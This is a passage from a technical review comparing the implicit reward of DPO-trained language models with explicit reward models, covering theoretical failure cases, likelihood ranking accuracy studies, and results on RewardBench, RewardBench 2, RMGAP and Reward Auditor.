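Here $P^*$ is the true chance that people prefer $y$, $P_{\hat r}$ is the chance that the implicit reward predicts, and $n$ is the number of times the pair appears in the data. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy class can express. If the true reward is in the set, up to a constant for each prompt, every term can be zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise the network can't fit every comparison exactly, and the counts determine which ones it fits less well.

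In their example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the policy has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$, which makes their probabilities proportional to 1, $e^{\theta}$ and $e^{-\theta}$. The reference model has $\theta = 0$ and gives each response a probability of 1/3. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are then 0, $\beta\theta$ and $-\beta\theta$. A positive $\theta$ correctly puts B above A but puts C last. A negative $\theta$ correctly puts C first but puts B last, so no value of $\theta$ gets all three comparisons right.

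Solving for the best $\theta$ under two sets of counts gives:

| | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Implicit reward, equal counts | 0 | −0.43 | 0.43 | 2 of 3 |
| Implicit reward, ten times as many A–B pairs | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 1 of 3 |

The switch happens when A–B pairs are about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds. Beyond that point, DPO ranks C, the best response, last, even though C wins plenty of comparisons in the data. With beta at 1 and the tenfold imbalance, training lowers the policy's average reward from the reference model's 1 to 0.90. The reference model writes all three responses equally often, so poor coverage doesn't explain the failure.

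An explicit reward model with a separate score for each response would learn the scores 0, 1 and 2 regardless of the counts. But an explicit model restricted to scores of the form 0, $t$ and $-t$ would fail exactly as DPO does. The example therefore favours the explicit model only if it can express more sets of scores than the DPO model.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds a trainable number to the implicit reward of each training response in the loss. A penalty restricts these numbers to parts of the reward that would not change the best policy within the class, at least for small movements from the reference model. In the example, B and C must therefore share the same number. Setting it 1.5 higher than A's, with $\beta\theta = -0.5$, reproduces the true leads exactly, whatever the counts. RLHF would choose the same $\theta$ when $\beta$ is large.

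This fixes the policy but only partly fixes the scorer, because the extra numbers exist only for training responses and a new response gets the plain log-ratio. In the example, the plain log-ratios are 0, −0.5 and 0.5, and B still ranks below A.

AuxDPO improved results on real models. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. DPO raised accuracy by 14.3% relative to the starting model, and AuxDPO raised it by 32.4%. These figures are for likelihood ranking accuracy, so they don't show whether the implicit reward improved. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was also large when they trained only a small part of the network, which fits their explanation, but it persisted when they trained the whole network.

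### Cases that favour DPO

Limited capacity can hurt either method. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the policies that RLHF and DPO would produce with infinite data and perfect optimisation, depending on what each network can represent:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
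| **Policy can't** | RLHF at least as good | Depends on the two learned rewards |

RLHF has the advantage over DPO when the reward is simpler than the best policy, as it may be if judging an answer is easier than writing one. The explicit reward model then learns the true reward, and reinforcement learning finds the best policy the model can represent. DPO has to express the reward through its policy, which can't represent it accurately. Collecting new preference pairs from the policy during training doesn't always remove this disadvantage.

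DPO has the advantage when the reward model is the weaker network. Shi and colleagues mention InstructGPT, which paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. If a reward model that small can't express the true reward but the policy network can express the optimal policy, only DPO's implicit reward recovers the true reward.

If neither network can represent its target exactly but both can express the same set of rewards, the two methods learn the same reward and perform equally well, because they minimise the same loss over the same set. This case is the closest to comparing two models built from the same language model, but changing the final layer changes which rewards a network can express, so the two methods won't necessarily perform equally well there.

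Shi and colleagues find that explicit rewards have a further advantage when data is finite. Suppose the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, and there are $n$ training pairs. They construct a task where DPO's estimation error is at least proportional to $d/n$, while reward learning can achieve roughly $k \log d / n$. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 92, compared with 10,000 for $d$. DPO can't exploit the sparsity because expressing the reward through a policy mixes the features together. But the better rate requires an estimator that explicitly limits how many features it uses. The ordinary reward-model loss has no such limit, so the result shows only that an explicit reward model could need far less data on such a task.

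### Must the optimal policy prefer the chosen response?

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims that DPO's derivation contains a hidden assumption, and that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF-optimal policy is more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one for every pair in the data. If this is right, the theory behind the implicit reward fails whenever the reference model strongly favours a rejected response.

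Write $\delta_\pi$ for a policy's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. For the optimal policy,

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \frac{r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)}{\beta}$$

Yang and colleagues correctly note that if $\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ is negative enough, $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is negative too, and the optimal policy still prefers the rejected response. They then argue that substituting $\pi^*$ into the Bradley-Terry model is invalid in such cases.

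DPO's substitution uses only the difference $\beta(\delta_{\pi^*} - \delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})$, which equals the reward difference between the chosen and rejected responses whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference model writes the chosen one 1% of the time. If the chosen response's reward is 1 higher and $\beta = 1$, people prefer it 73% of the time. The RLHF-optimal policy writes it only 2.7% of the time, which violates the supposed assumption that $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive. With enough labels, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward difference is also 1, and only the RLHF-optimal policy has that difference. Both methods therefore give the same policy, and the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly.

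So the derivation requires only that the log-ratios be in the right order, $\delta_{\pi^*} > \delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$, which holds whenever the chosen response has the higher reward. Yang and colleagues state this weaker condition just before they formalise the stronger one.

Their paper also argues that DPO can get stuck at policies that prefer the rejected response, because the gradient is small when the reference model strongly disfavours the chosen one. This is wrong at the start of training, when every implicit reward lead is zero and every pair therefore has the same weight of 0.5 in the gradient. The weight shrinks as the lead grows. With beta at 0.1 and $\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} = -50$, the policy reaches even odds only at a lead of 5, where the weight has fallen to 0.007. Training could well stop before then, leaving a policy that tends to write the worse response even though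 its implicit reward favours the better one.

The remaining objection is to the RLHF objective, which DPO inherits. The policy with the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence may be one that usually writes the worse response. IPO has the same problem. Chen and colleagues prove that a policy with zero IPO loss still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one if the reference model made it sufficiently more likely.

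Yang and colleagues' remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a margin to the loss, which is larger when the two responses are improbable under the reference model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, their CPO-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 32.6% of comparisons, against 28.9% for DPO. That is a reason to consider CPO for training a chatbot, but it has a drawback for a reward model. The log-ratio now contains the margin as well as the reward difference, so its size depends partly on how improbable the text was under the reference model.

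## Why a tuned model's own probabilities rank responses poorly

Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that if a model starts out giving the worse response in a pair the higher probability, DPO rarely reverses that ranking. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested gave the better response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs. A policy's own probability is therefore a poor score for ranking responses. These low figures don't apply to the implicit reward, which is a different score.

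### Released models up to early 2024

Chen and colleagues surveyed 16 open models on 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets. The models are old by now, ranging from GPT-2 (2019) to Google's Gemma 7B (February 2024). For Zephyr 7B and Tülu 2 7B, both from late 2023, the survey includes the versions from before and after DPO. Each cell below gives the likelihood ranking accuracy by raw probability, then by length-normalised probability, which averages the log-probability over a response's tokens:

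| | HH-RLHF | SHP | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.0% / 49.9% | 23.9% / 40.6% | 40.2% / 50.2% |
| Zephyr 7B before DPO | 46.2% / 49.5% | 23.5% / 43.9% | 41.5% / 54.5% |
| Zephyr 7B after DPO | 46.5% / 50.9% | 23.4% / 42.5% | 42.1% / 54.3% |
| Tülu 2 7B before DPO | 46.7% / 51.8% | 23.4% / 44.4% | 41.9% / 53.2% |
| Tülu 2 7B after DPO | 46.1% / 51.4% | 23.4% / 45.3% | 42.1% / 53.4% |

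HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of chatbot conversations labeled by crowdworkers. SHP pairs Reddit replies and labels each pair using their upvotes. AlpacaFarm has labels from four people per pair.

DPO changed no model's accuracy by more than 1.4 points, and the tuned models did little better than GPT-2. Every model scored below 50% when responses were ranked by raw probability, probably because each extra token lowers a response's probability, while annotators tend to prefer longer responses. On SHP the effect is so strong that reversing Zephyr's ranking would be right about 77% of the time. Length normalisation removes much of this bias, but accuracy is then still close to chance.

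Zephyr did no better on UltraFeedback, the dataset used for its DPO training. Each prompt has four responses, and with length normalisation Zephyr ranked all four correctly 3.5% of the time, compared with 4.2% for random guessing. The only high scores came from a synthetic dataset, where Zephyr scored 95%, but it had scored 94% before DPO, and GPT-2 scored 81.5%.

### What perfect training would achieve

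Even perfect DPO training wouldn't give 100%, because the KL penalty ties the policy to the reference model. Chen and colleagues derived what the ideal policy would do with a pair if a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the chosen response:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

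The fraction with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ compares how likely the reference model is to write each response. The bracket is the odds that a person prefers the chosen one, so 80% agreement gives odds of 4. The exponent $1/\beta$ sets how much those odds count against the reference model's ratio. With $\beta$ at 0.1, odds of 4 become $4^{10}$, about a million, so the ideal policy ranks the chosen response higher only if the reference model was less than about a million times likelier to write the rejected one. At the same 80% agreement, raising $\beta$ to 1 lowers that limit to a factor of 4. With $\beta$ at 0.1 but only 60% agreement, the limit is about 58.

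The *idealised ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the left-hand side exceeds 1. Chen and colleagues computed it on AlpacaFarm, where the four labels per pair give an estimate of $\alpha$. Because they didn't know every model's beta, they tried five values from 0.01 to 10 and reported the lowest, median and highest result. Zephyr's actual accuracy was 42% by raw probability, against a median ideal of 99%, and 54% with length normalisation, against a median ideal of 98%. Tülu 2's results were nearly the same. Llama 2 7B Chat, which was tuned with RLHF, also fell short, with 40% by raw probability against a median ideal of 99%.

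These ideal figures are probably too high. When all four people agreed, Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to about 0.999, which is far higher than four votes can justify.

The figures for raw probability are also hard to reconcile with the formula. A smaller beta always gives the chosen response a bigger boost, so Zephyr's lowest ideal figure, 90%, must come from a beta of 10. At that beta, even odds of 999 to 1 only double the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's. Zephyr's reference model ranked 41.5% of the pairs correctly, so to reach 90%, it would have to favour the rejected response by a factor of less than two in almost half of all pairs. The probabilities of whole responses are rarely that close. The length-normalised figures have a different problem, since they apply a boost meant for the whole response to a per-token average.

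In 2026, Yang and colleagues reported a much lower ceiling on ranking accuracy for a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With beta at 0.1, they found that the ideal policy would favour the rejected response in 45.5% of pairs, so training could not raise accuracy above about 55% without departing from the RLHF optimum. In their data, the reference model's log-ratios have a standard deviation of 46.69, and human preference shifts them by only 0.20 on average.

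That shift looks too small. At a beta of 0.1, it implies an average reward difference of 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that people prefer the chosen response only 50.5% of the time. The labels would then be close to noise. The reward scores probably weren't on the Bradley-Terry scale. The true ceiling could lie almost anywhere between the two estimates, so nobody knows how much of the shortfall is a failure of training and how much is the intended effect of the KL penalty.

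### Why DPO rarely reverses a ranking

Chen and colleagues also ran DPO themselves on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each for GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B. They tracked 1,000 training pairs, grouping them by whether the reference model and the current policy each ranked them correctly.

In the Pythia run described in most detail, the loss fell steadily, but DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time the loss on held-out pairs reached its minimum. Training had mostly widened the reward margins on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was overfitting.

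A short theorem in the same paper explains this. Let $c$ be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the chosen one. The policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the DPO loss on that pair satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

The reason is that the loss depends only on the chosen response's lead in implicit reward. The policy's own log-probability lead is that implicit-reward lead divided by beta, minus $c$, so the lead in implicit reward has to reach $\beta c$ before the policy changes its preference. With beta at 0.1:

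| $c$ | Reference model's odds for the rejected response | Lead in implicit reward needed | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Even | 0 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 1 | 0.313 |
| 50 | $5 \times 10^{21}$ to 1 | 5 | 0.0067 |

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. If the reference log-ratio is 10 against the chosen response, the loss has to fall by more than half before the tuned model ranks that response higher. If the log-ratio is 50, the loss has to fall to about a hundredth of its starting value.

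Much larger log-ratios occur in real data. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user who has been asking about VPN services says they will check a review site. The rejected reply is "You're welcome." and the chosen reply is a long paragraph on how to compare providers. Pythia's log-ratio against the chosen reply is 457.6, so with beta at 0.1 the loss would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ to reverse the ranking. No training run will reach a loss that low, and it isn't obvious that one should. A short reply will always be far more probable than any particular long one, so even the ideal policy would almost certainly give the rejected reply the higher probability.

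These results rule out ranking responses by the policy's raw probability, but not by the implicit reward, which subtracts the reference model's log-probability and so removes the initial preference that causes the misrankings. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction, and their training runs offer mild evidence for the implicit reward. On pairs that the policy ranked wrongly throughout training, the average reward margin still rose from zero, which means the implicit reward came to favour the preferred responses on average.

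That evidence is limited to training pairs, and it holds only on average. The VPN pair's loss averaged 3.05 across the three seeds, well above its starting value of 0.693, so the implicit reward also ranked that pair wrongly in at least one run.

Anyone who scores responses with a DPO model but doesn't have its reference model is using the DPO model's raw probabilities, so Chen and colleagues' results apply in full.

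### Ranking accuracy and win rate

A tuned model can improve at writing responses without improving at ranking them, or the reverse. Chen and colleagues tracked a Pythia 2.8B model through one pass over the DPO data and had GPT-4 compare 500 of its responses with the reference model's. Early in training, the win rate and the likelihood ranking accuracy rose together. As the weights moved further from the reference model's, the ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling then, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the drop in win rate.

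Chen and colleagues then varied how much the reference model counts in the DPO loss by multiplying its log-ratio by a factor between 0 and 2. A factor of 1 is ordinary DPO, and 0 removes the reference model from the loss. The win rate and the ranking accuracy moved together for factors of 1.25 and above. They suspect that widening the margin too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining, but they didn't test this.

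*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a more general reason why the measures can disagree. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs counts every pair equally, even if the model would almost never write either response. A model can therefore improve on those pairs while the text it does write gets worse. The paper also applies this argument to reward accuracy, and cites earlier experiments in which both kinds of accuracy correlated only weakly with win rate. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) adds that DPO-style rewards weight all tokens equally, even though an early mistake in generation can ruin the rest of the response.

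Developers usually release the checkpoint that writes best. If they choose it by win rate, they may pass over a checkpoint that would make a better reward model.

### SimPO makes likelihood the reward

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, tried to close the gap by dropping the reference model and training the policy's likelihood to be the reward. Their Simple Preference Optimization defines it as

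$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The loss is the usual one with a target margin $\gamma$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_c) - r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_r) - \gamma\big)$$

Dividing a response's log-probability by its length stops short responses from ranking higher just because they have fewer tokens. Suppose a chosen response of 120 tokens has a log-probability of −120 and a rejected one of 5 tokens has −8. The rejected response is $e^{112}$ times more probable, but the chosen one has the better average per token, −1.0 against −1.6. With beta at 2, the SimPO rewards are −2.0 and −3.2, so the chosen response leads by 1.2. The loss subtracts a margin $\gamma$ from that lead. If $\gamma$ is 1, the difference is 0.2 and the loss is 0.60, so training keeps widening the lead.

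Meng and colleagues first measured the mismatch in DPO. A DPO model's average log-likelihood wrongly ranked almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that its implicit reward ranked correctly. This is more direct evidence than the survey of released models, because it compares both scores on the same pairs. SimPO avoids the mismatch because its reward is the average log-likelihood multiplied by a constant.

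On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where GPT-4 compares responses, a Mistral 7B model trained with SimPO won 21.5% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 15.1% for DPO. SimPO won 16.8% without the target margin and 11.9% without length normalisation. This last version had learned to write long, repetitive text, because it could satisfy the loss on pairs with a long chosen response only by inflating the probability of long responses in general.

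SimPO's reward also ranked held-out UltraFeedback pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. So training can make a policy's likelihood a usable score, and scoring then takes one model instead of two. But the held-out pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the comparison doesn't show which reward does better on unfamiliar responses. The trade-off with writing quality also remained. As Meng and colleagues increased $\gamma$, reward accuracy kept rising, while the win rate rose and then fell.

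SimPO's reward also isn't derived from the RLHF objective, as Yang and colleagues point out, so the theorem that links each policy to the reward it is optimal for doesn't apply. Nothing in the loss keeps the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but acknowledge that a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

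SimPO's reward agrees only with the average likelihood per token, although *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes it as agreeing with the likelihood at generation time. Models sample text from the raw probability, and there is no standard way to sample from the length-normalised version. In the example above, SimPO's reward is higher for the long response, but the model is far more likely to write the short one.

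### Newer models

Later studies found similar problems in newer models. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B models with several methods and scored them by the policy's likelihood on RM-Bench. This benchmark varies the style of the two responses independently of which one is better. The better response has the better style in easy pairs, the same style in normal pairs and the worse style in hard pairs. For the Llama-3-8B base model, the results were:

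| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.6% | 57.4% | 15.0% | 54.6% |
| SimPO | 87.5% | 60.2% | 23.3% | 56.9% |
| AMaPO | 87.8% | 62.6% | 25.4% | 58.6% |

A scorer that looked only at style would get 100%, 50% and 0%. DPO's likelihoods came close to that pattern in all four models that Deng and colleagues trained, with between 13% and 19% on hard pairs. SimPO helped a little, and AMaPO helped slightly more. AMaPO modifies SimPO by giving a larger target margin to pairs whose lead is below the batch average and no margin to the rest.

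The likelihoods did better on UltraFeedback, as expected, since the models had trained on that dataset or on responses to its prompts. For the same base model, DPO ranked 64.7% of pairs correctly when the prompts and the models that wrote the responses were both familiar, and 60.3% when both were new. SimPO's figures were 78.1% and 76.3%. The drop may understate the effect of unfamiliar text, because each new pair contains the best and worst of several responses, which should make it easier to rank.

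Deng and colleagues criticise DPO for giving too little weight in training to pairs where the policy assigns the rejected response a higher likelihood than the preferred one. DPO may well give little weight to such a pair once the implicit reward ranks it correctly, but this is a flaw only if responses are scored by their likelihood.

Yang and colleagues' training runs show the same split between the policy's probabilities and its implicit reward. They made deliberately bad reference models by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected responses, then ran DPO on correctly labelled pairs. During training they counted the pairs for which the policy had moved towards the chosen response but still favoured the rejected one. The count started at zero and rose quickly, and for many pairs the chosen response then stayed slightly less probable than the rejected one. Yang and colleagues call this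 region the "undesirable solution space". It is undesirable for a chatbot, which should favour the chosen response, but the implicit reward ranks every pair in it correctly.

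## How released DPO models score on reward-model benchmarks

Reward-model benchmarks measure reward accuracy, though some require the better response to outscore several worse ones instead of just one. For a DPO model, each response's score is normally the implicit reward.

A survey of released models shows how well a DPO model downloaded today would work as a scorer. It is much less useful for explaining why one model beats another, because released models differ in many ways at once.

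### RewardBench

In the first large survey, RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues tested over 80 models in 2024. Its 2,985 pairs fall into four sections. The Chat section has fairly easy comparisons, while Chat Hard includes well-written answers to a subtly different question. The Safety section tests whether a model prefers a refusal when a request is dangerous but not when it only sounds dangerous. The Reasoning section pairs correct code with buggy code and correct maths with incorrect maths. A fifth section, Prior Sets, takes pairs from four older preference datasets and has half the weight of each of the others.

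| | Reward | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM Llama 3 8B | Explicit | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 79.3 | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | Implicit | 77.4 | 96.6 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 89.4 | 48.4 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Implicit | 76.1 | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
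| Zephyr 7B Alpha | Implicit | 73.4 | 91.6 | 62.5 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 53.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | Implicit | 69.8 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 41.2 |

Most of these DPO models did well on Chat, and some did well on Reasoning. Tülu 2 DPO 70B beat ArmoRM on Chat, despite finishing 12.9 points behind it overall. But on Prior Sets the DPO models were close to chance, while good explicit reward models scored about 74%.

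Some explicit models had trained on other pairs from the same datasets, which explains at most part of the Prior Sets result. Starling-RM-34B, an explicit model without that training, still scored 71.4%, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 73.6% when prompted to act as a judge. Lambert and colleagues left the cause of the result open.

Including the Prior Sets section also widens the overall gap. RM-Mistral-7B and Zephyr 7B Alpha both come from Mistral 7B, and RM-Mistral-7B leads by 5.9 points overall. Averaging only the four main sections cuts that lead to 3.9 points, and Zephyr scores higher on Chat Hard.

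Larger DPO models did not reliably score higher. Tülu 2's overall score rose from 71.7 at 7 billion parameters to 73.4 at 13 billion and 76.1 at 70 billion, but Qwen1.5 Chat scored 68.7 at 7 billion, 69.8 at 14 billion and 68.2 at 72 billion. The 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM scored higher than all of them, though it had a newer base model than any Tülu 2 model.

### Missing and wrong reference models

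Lambert and colleagues couldn't always tell which reference model a DPO model needed. The releases of Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and the Qwen chat models, for example, stated only that DPO was part of the training, so the reference could have been the pretrained model or a version already fine-tuned on example answers.

Lambert and colleagues tried the usual fallback, the policy's probability alone, on 14 DPO models whose scores they could also compute with a reference. All 14 got worse, by between 4.5 and 18.0 points on average over the four main sections. The damage was very uneven:

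| | Change without the reference model |
|---|---|
| Chat | −16.2 to +35.8 points |
| Chat Hard | −30.7 to −9.7 |
| Safety | −48.7 to −9.8 |
| Reasoning | −1.6 to +13.7 |

Reasoning scores probably held up because the correct and buggy programs often differ by only one or two tokens, so length hardly matters. Even before DPO, a language model trained on a lot of code assigns the buggy version a lower probability. A good Reasoning score is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything about preferences from DPO.

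Removing the reference model raised the Chat scores of the three Qwen models by 25 to 36 points and lowered those of the other 11 models. Perhaps the reference in the test wasn't the one Qwen's developers had used, in which case Qwen's poor Chat scores are weak evidence about its implicit reward. This is only a guess, because the same reference helped a lot on Chat Hard and Safety.

Using the wrong reference model on purpose was worse than using none. When Lambert and colleagues substituted a similar model with a different base, accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. The algebra shows why. If $q$ is the substitute, the score becomes

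$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} = \hat r(x,y) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

The last term measures how much two base models disagree about the text, not which response is better. In the earlier example with beta at 0.1, the tuned policy's log-probabilities were −52 for the chosen response and −48 for the rejected one, and the correct reference gave rewards of 0.8 and 0.2. If the substitute reference's log-probabilities are −55 and −58, the rewards become 0.3 and 1.0, so the rejected response scores higher.

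If the developers published the pairs used for DPO, anyone unsure which reference model is correct can test a candidate on some of them. The correct reference should give high reward accuracy, since DPO trained the implicit reward on those pairs.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. On most items the model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original.

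The paper reports no implicit-reward scores for DPO models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an explicit reward model, leads with 84.1%. Language models acting as judges follow closely, including LMUnit with 82.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 79.5%. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example to test prompted judges in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), but it has no current score for the implicit reward.

Malik and colleagues built explicit reward models by adding a scoring layer to Tülu 3 8B at different stages of its training, including after DPO, and then training it on preference pairs. With their largest data mixture, the best model that started from the DPO version scored 68.7%, and the best that started from the version before DPO scored 68.2%. With Tülu's own preference data, the scores were 62.0% and 63.5% respectively. So starting from the DPO version made little difference to the explicit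 reward model. A team can turn a DPO model into an explicit scorer, but this takes the extra training run that the implicit reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores were a good guide to how well reward models work in best-of-n sampling, but a poor guide for reinforcement learning. When 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses per prompt, their scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. In reinforcement learning, nine reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.7% all produced policies of about the same quality. The original RewardBench had a similar weakness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF.

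### RMGAP

The most recent scores for implicit rewards come from *RMGAP*, published in May 2026. It tests whether a reward model's scores reflect the kind of answer the user wants. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to the same basic question in different styles, and four prompts that each call for one of those styles. In an item about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise definition for a legal document, and another asks for a conversational explanation for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

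Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the response that fits the prompt scores higher than one that doesn't. Best-of-four accuracy requires it to score higher than all three others.

| | Reward | Pairwise, chat prompts | Pairwise, all four domains | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 73.1% | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Explicit | 71.0% | 68.0% | 46.6% |
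| Tülu 3 8B RM | Explicit | 65.1% | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Implicit | 56.4% | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr 7B Beta | Implicit | 55.6% | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| Random guessing | | 50% | 50% | 25% |

These low scores are evidence that the two DPO models' implicit rewards barely change with the requested style. A scorer that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four responses in the same order would get exactly 50%, however well it could tell good writing from bad, because every pair of responses appears once with a prompt that favours the first and once with a prompt that favours the second. The scores don't show whether the models can recognise a wrong answer, because *RMGAP*'s pipeline filters out incorrect maths and code.

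However, the DPO models were about as consistent as Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B when a prompt was reworded. They ranked all four responses identically under all three phrasings 59% and 56% of the time, compared with 58% for Skywork. This is weak evidence that they are good reward models, because a scorer that ignored the prompt would be consistent 100% of the time.

Dividing by the reference model's probabilities may be part of the problem. A model fine-tuned on example answers already gives formal text a higher probability when the prompt asks for a legal definition. The policy and the reference model share this tendency, so it largely cancels in the log-ratio, leaving only what DPO changed. Consistent with this explanation, *RMGAP* got 61.3%, well above either DPO model, by scoring responses with the token probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, putting most of the weight on the first few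 tokens and using no reference model. But Qwen2.5 is a different model, and nobody has tested the explanation directly by scoring the Tülu policy with and without the reference model on these items.

Explicit reward models don't always score higher than DPO models here. RM-Mistral-7B did well on RewardBench but got 50.0% on pairs and 25.2% on best of four, below both DPO models. Scores that close to chance could also mean that something went wrong when running the model.

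### Reward Auditor

*Reward Auditor* (December 2025) measures how a reward model's confidence changes when the text changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability that the better response wins, so it can fall even if the ranking stays correct. Five of the ten changes, such as typos or an irrelevant web link, affect the prompt. The other five affect the responses: synonyms, a longer version, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with longer, formatted text.

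Only two of the 26 models with results for chat prompts are DPO models. Tülu 2 DPO 13B was one of four models with no statistically significant loss of confidence under any change. SOLAR 10.7B Instruct's confidence fell under all five changes to the responses, but not under the five changes to the prompt. Its average loss from Markdown formatting was 0.91 times the standard deviation of the loss across pairs, the largest effect for any model.

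The audit results for the two models differ too much to support calling implicit rewards robust or fragile as a class. Passing the audit also doesn't show that Tülu is an accurate reward model, because a model that assigned scores at random would also show no systematic loss of confidence.

### What could explain the gap

The best explicit reward model beat the best DPO model by about 12 points on RewardBench and 15 on RMGAP. That is reason enough to choose an explicit reward model when selecting a scorer from the models in these surveys. However, DPO may not have caused the gap, as there are several other possible causes.

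Data and starting point can each produce a gap almost this large between two *explicit* models. Malik and colleagues trained several reward models with the same learning rate, each for one pass through the data, and also ran them on the original RewardBench:

| Starting model | Preference data | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B before DPO | Tülu | 78.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B before DPO | Skywork | 87.1% |
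| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 89.3% |

Changing the data added 8.3 points, and changing the starting model added 10.5, even though both starting models come from the same pretrained Llama. ArmoRM used a newer base model than most of the DPO models it beat in 2024, so its lead could have come from the base model rather than from any weakness in the implicit reward.

Data matters just as much among DPO models. Zephyr Alpha and Zephyr Beta differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data, but Alpha scored 74.3% on RewardBench's Safety section and Beta scored 61.0%. Explicit reward models and DPO models can also fail in the same way. When a request was dangerous, UltraRM-13B, an explicit reward model, preferred the refusal only 18% of the time, and the DPO-trained Zephyr 7B Gemma did so 25% of the time. Lambert and colleagues attribute these low scores to a focus on helpfulness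 without a strong notion of safety.

The developers also had different aims. Those who released DPO models wanted good chatbots and had little reason to care how the implicit reward ranked other models' text, while developers of explicit reward models could check their work against RewardBench and adjust it. Malik and colleagues found that their own models performed more consistently across the two versions of the benchmark than other teams' models did, and they suspect that some of those other models were fitted too closely to the first version.

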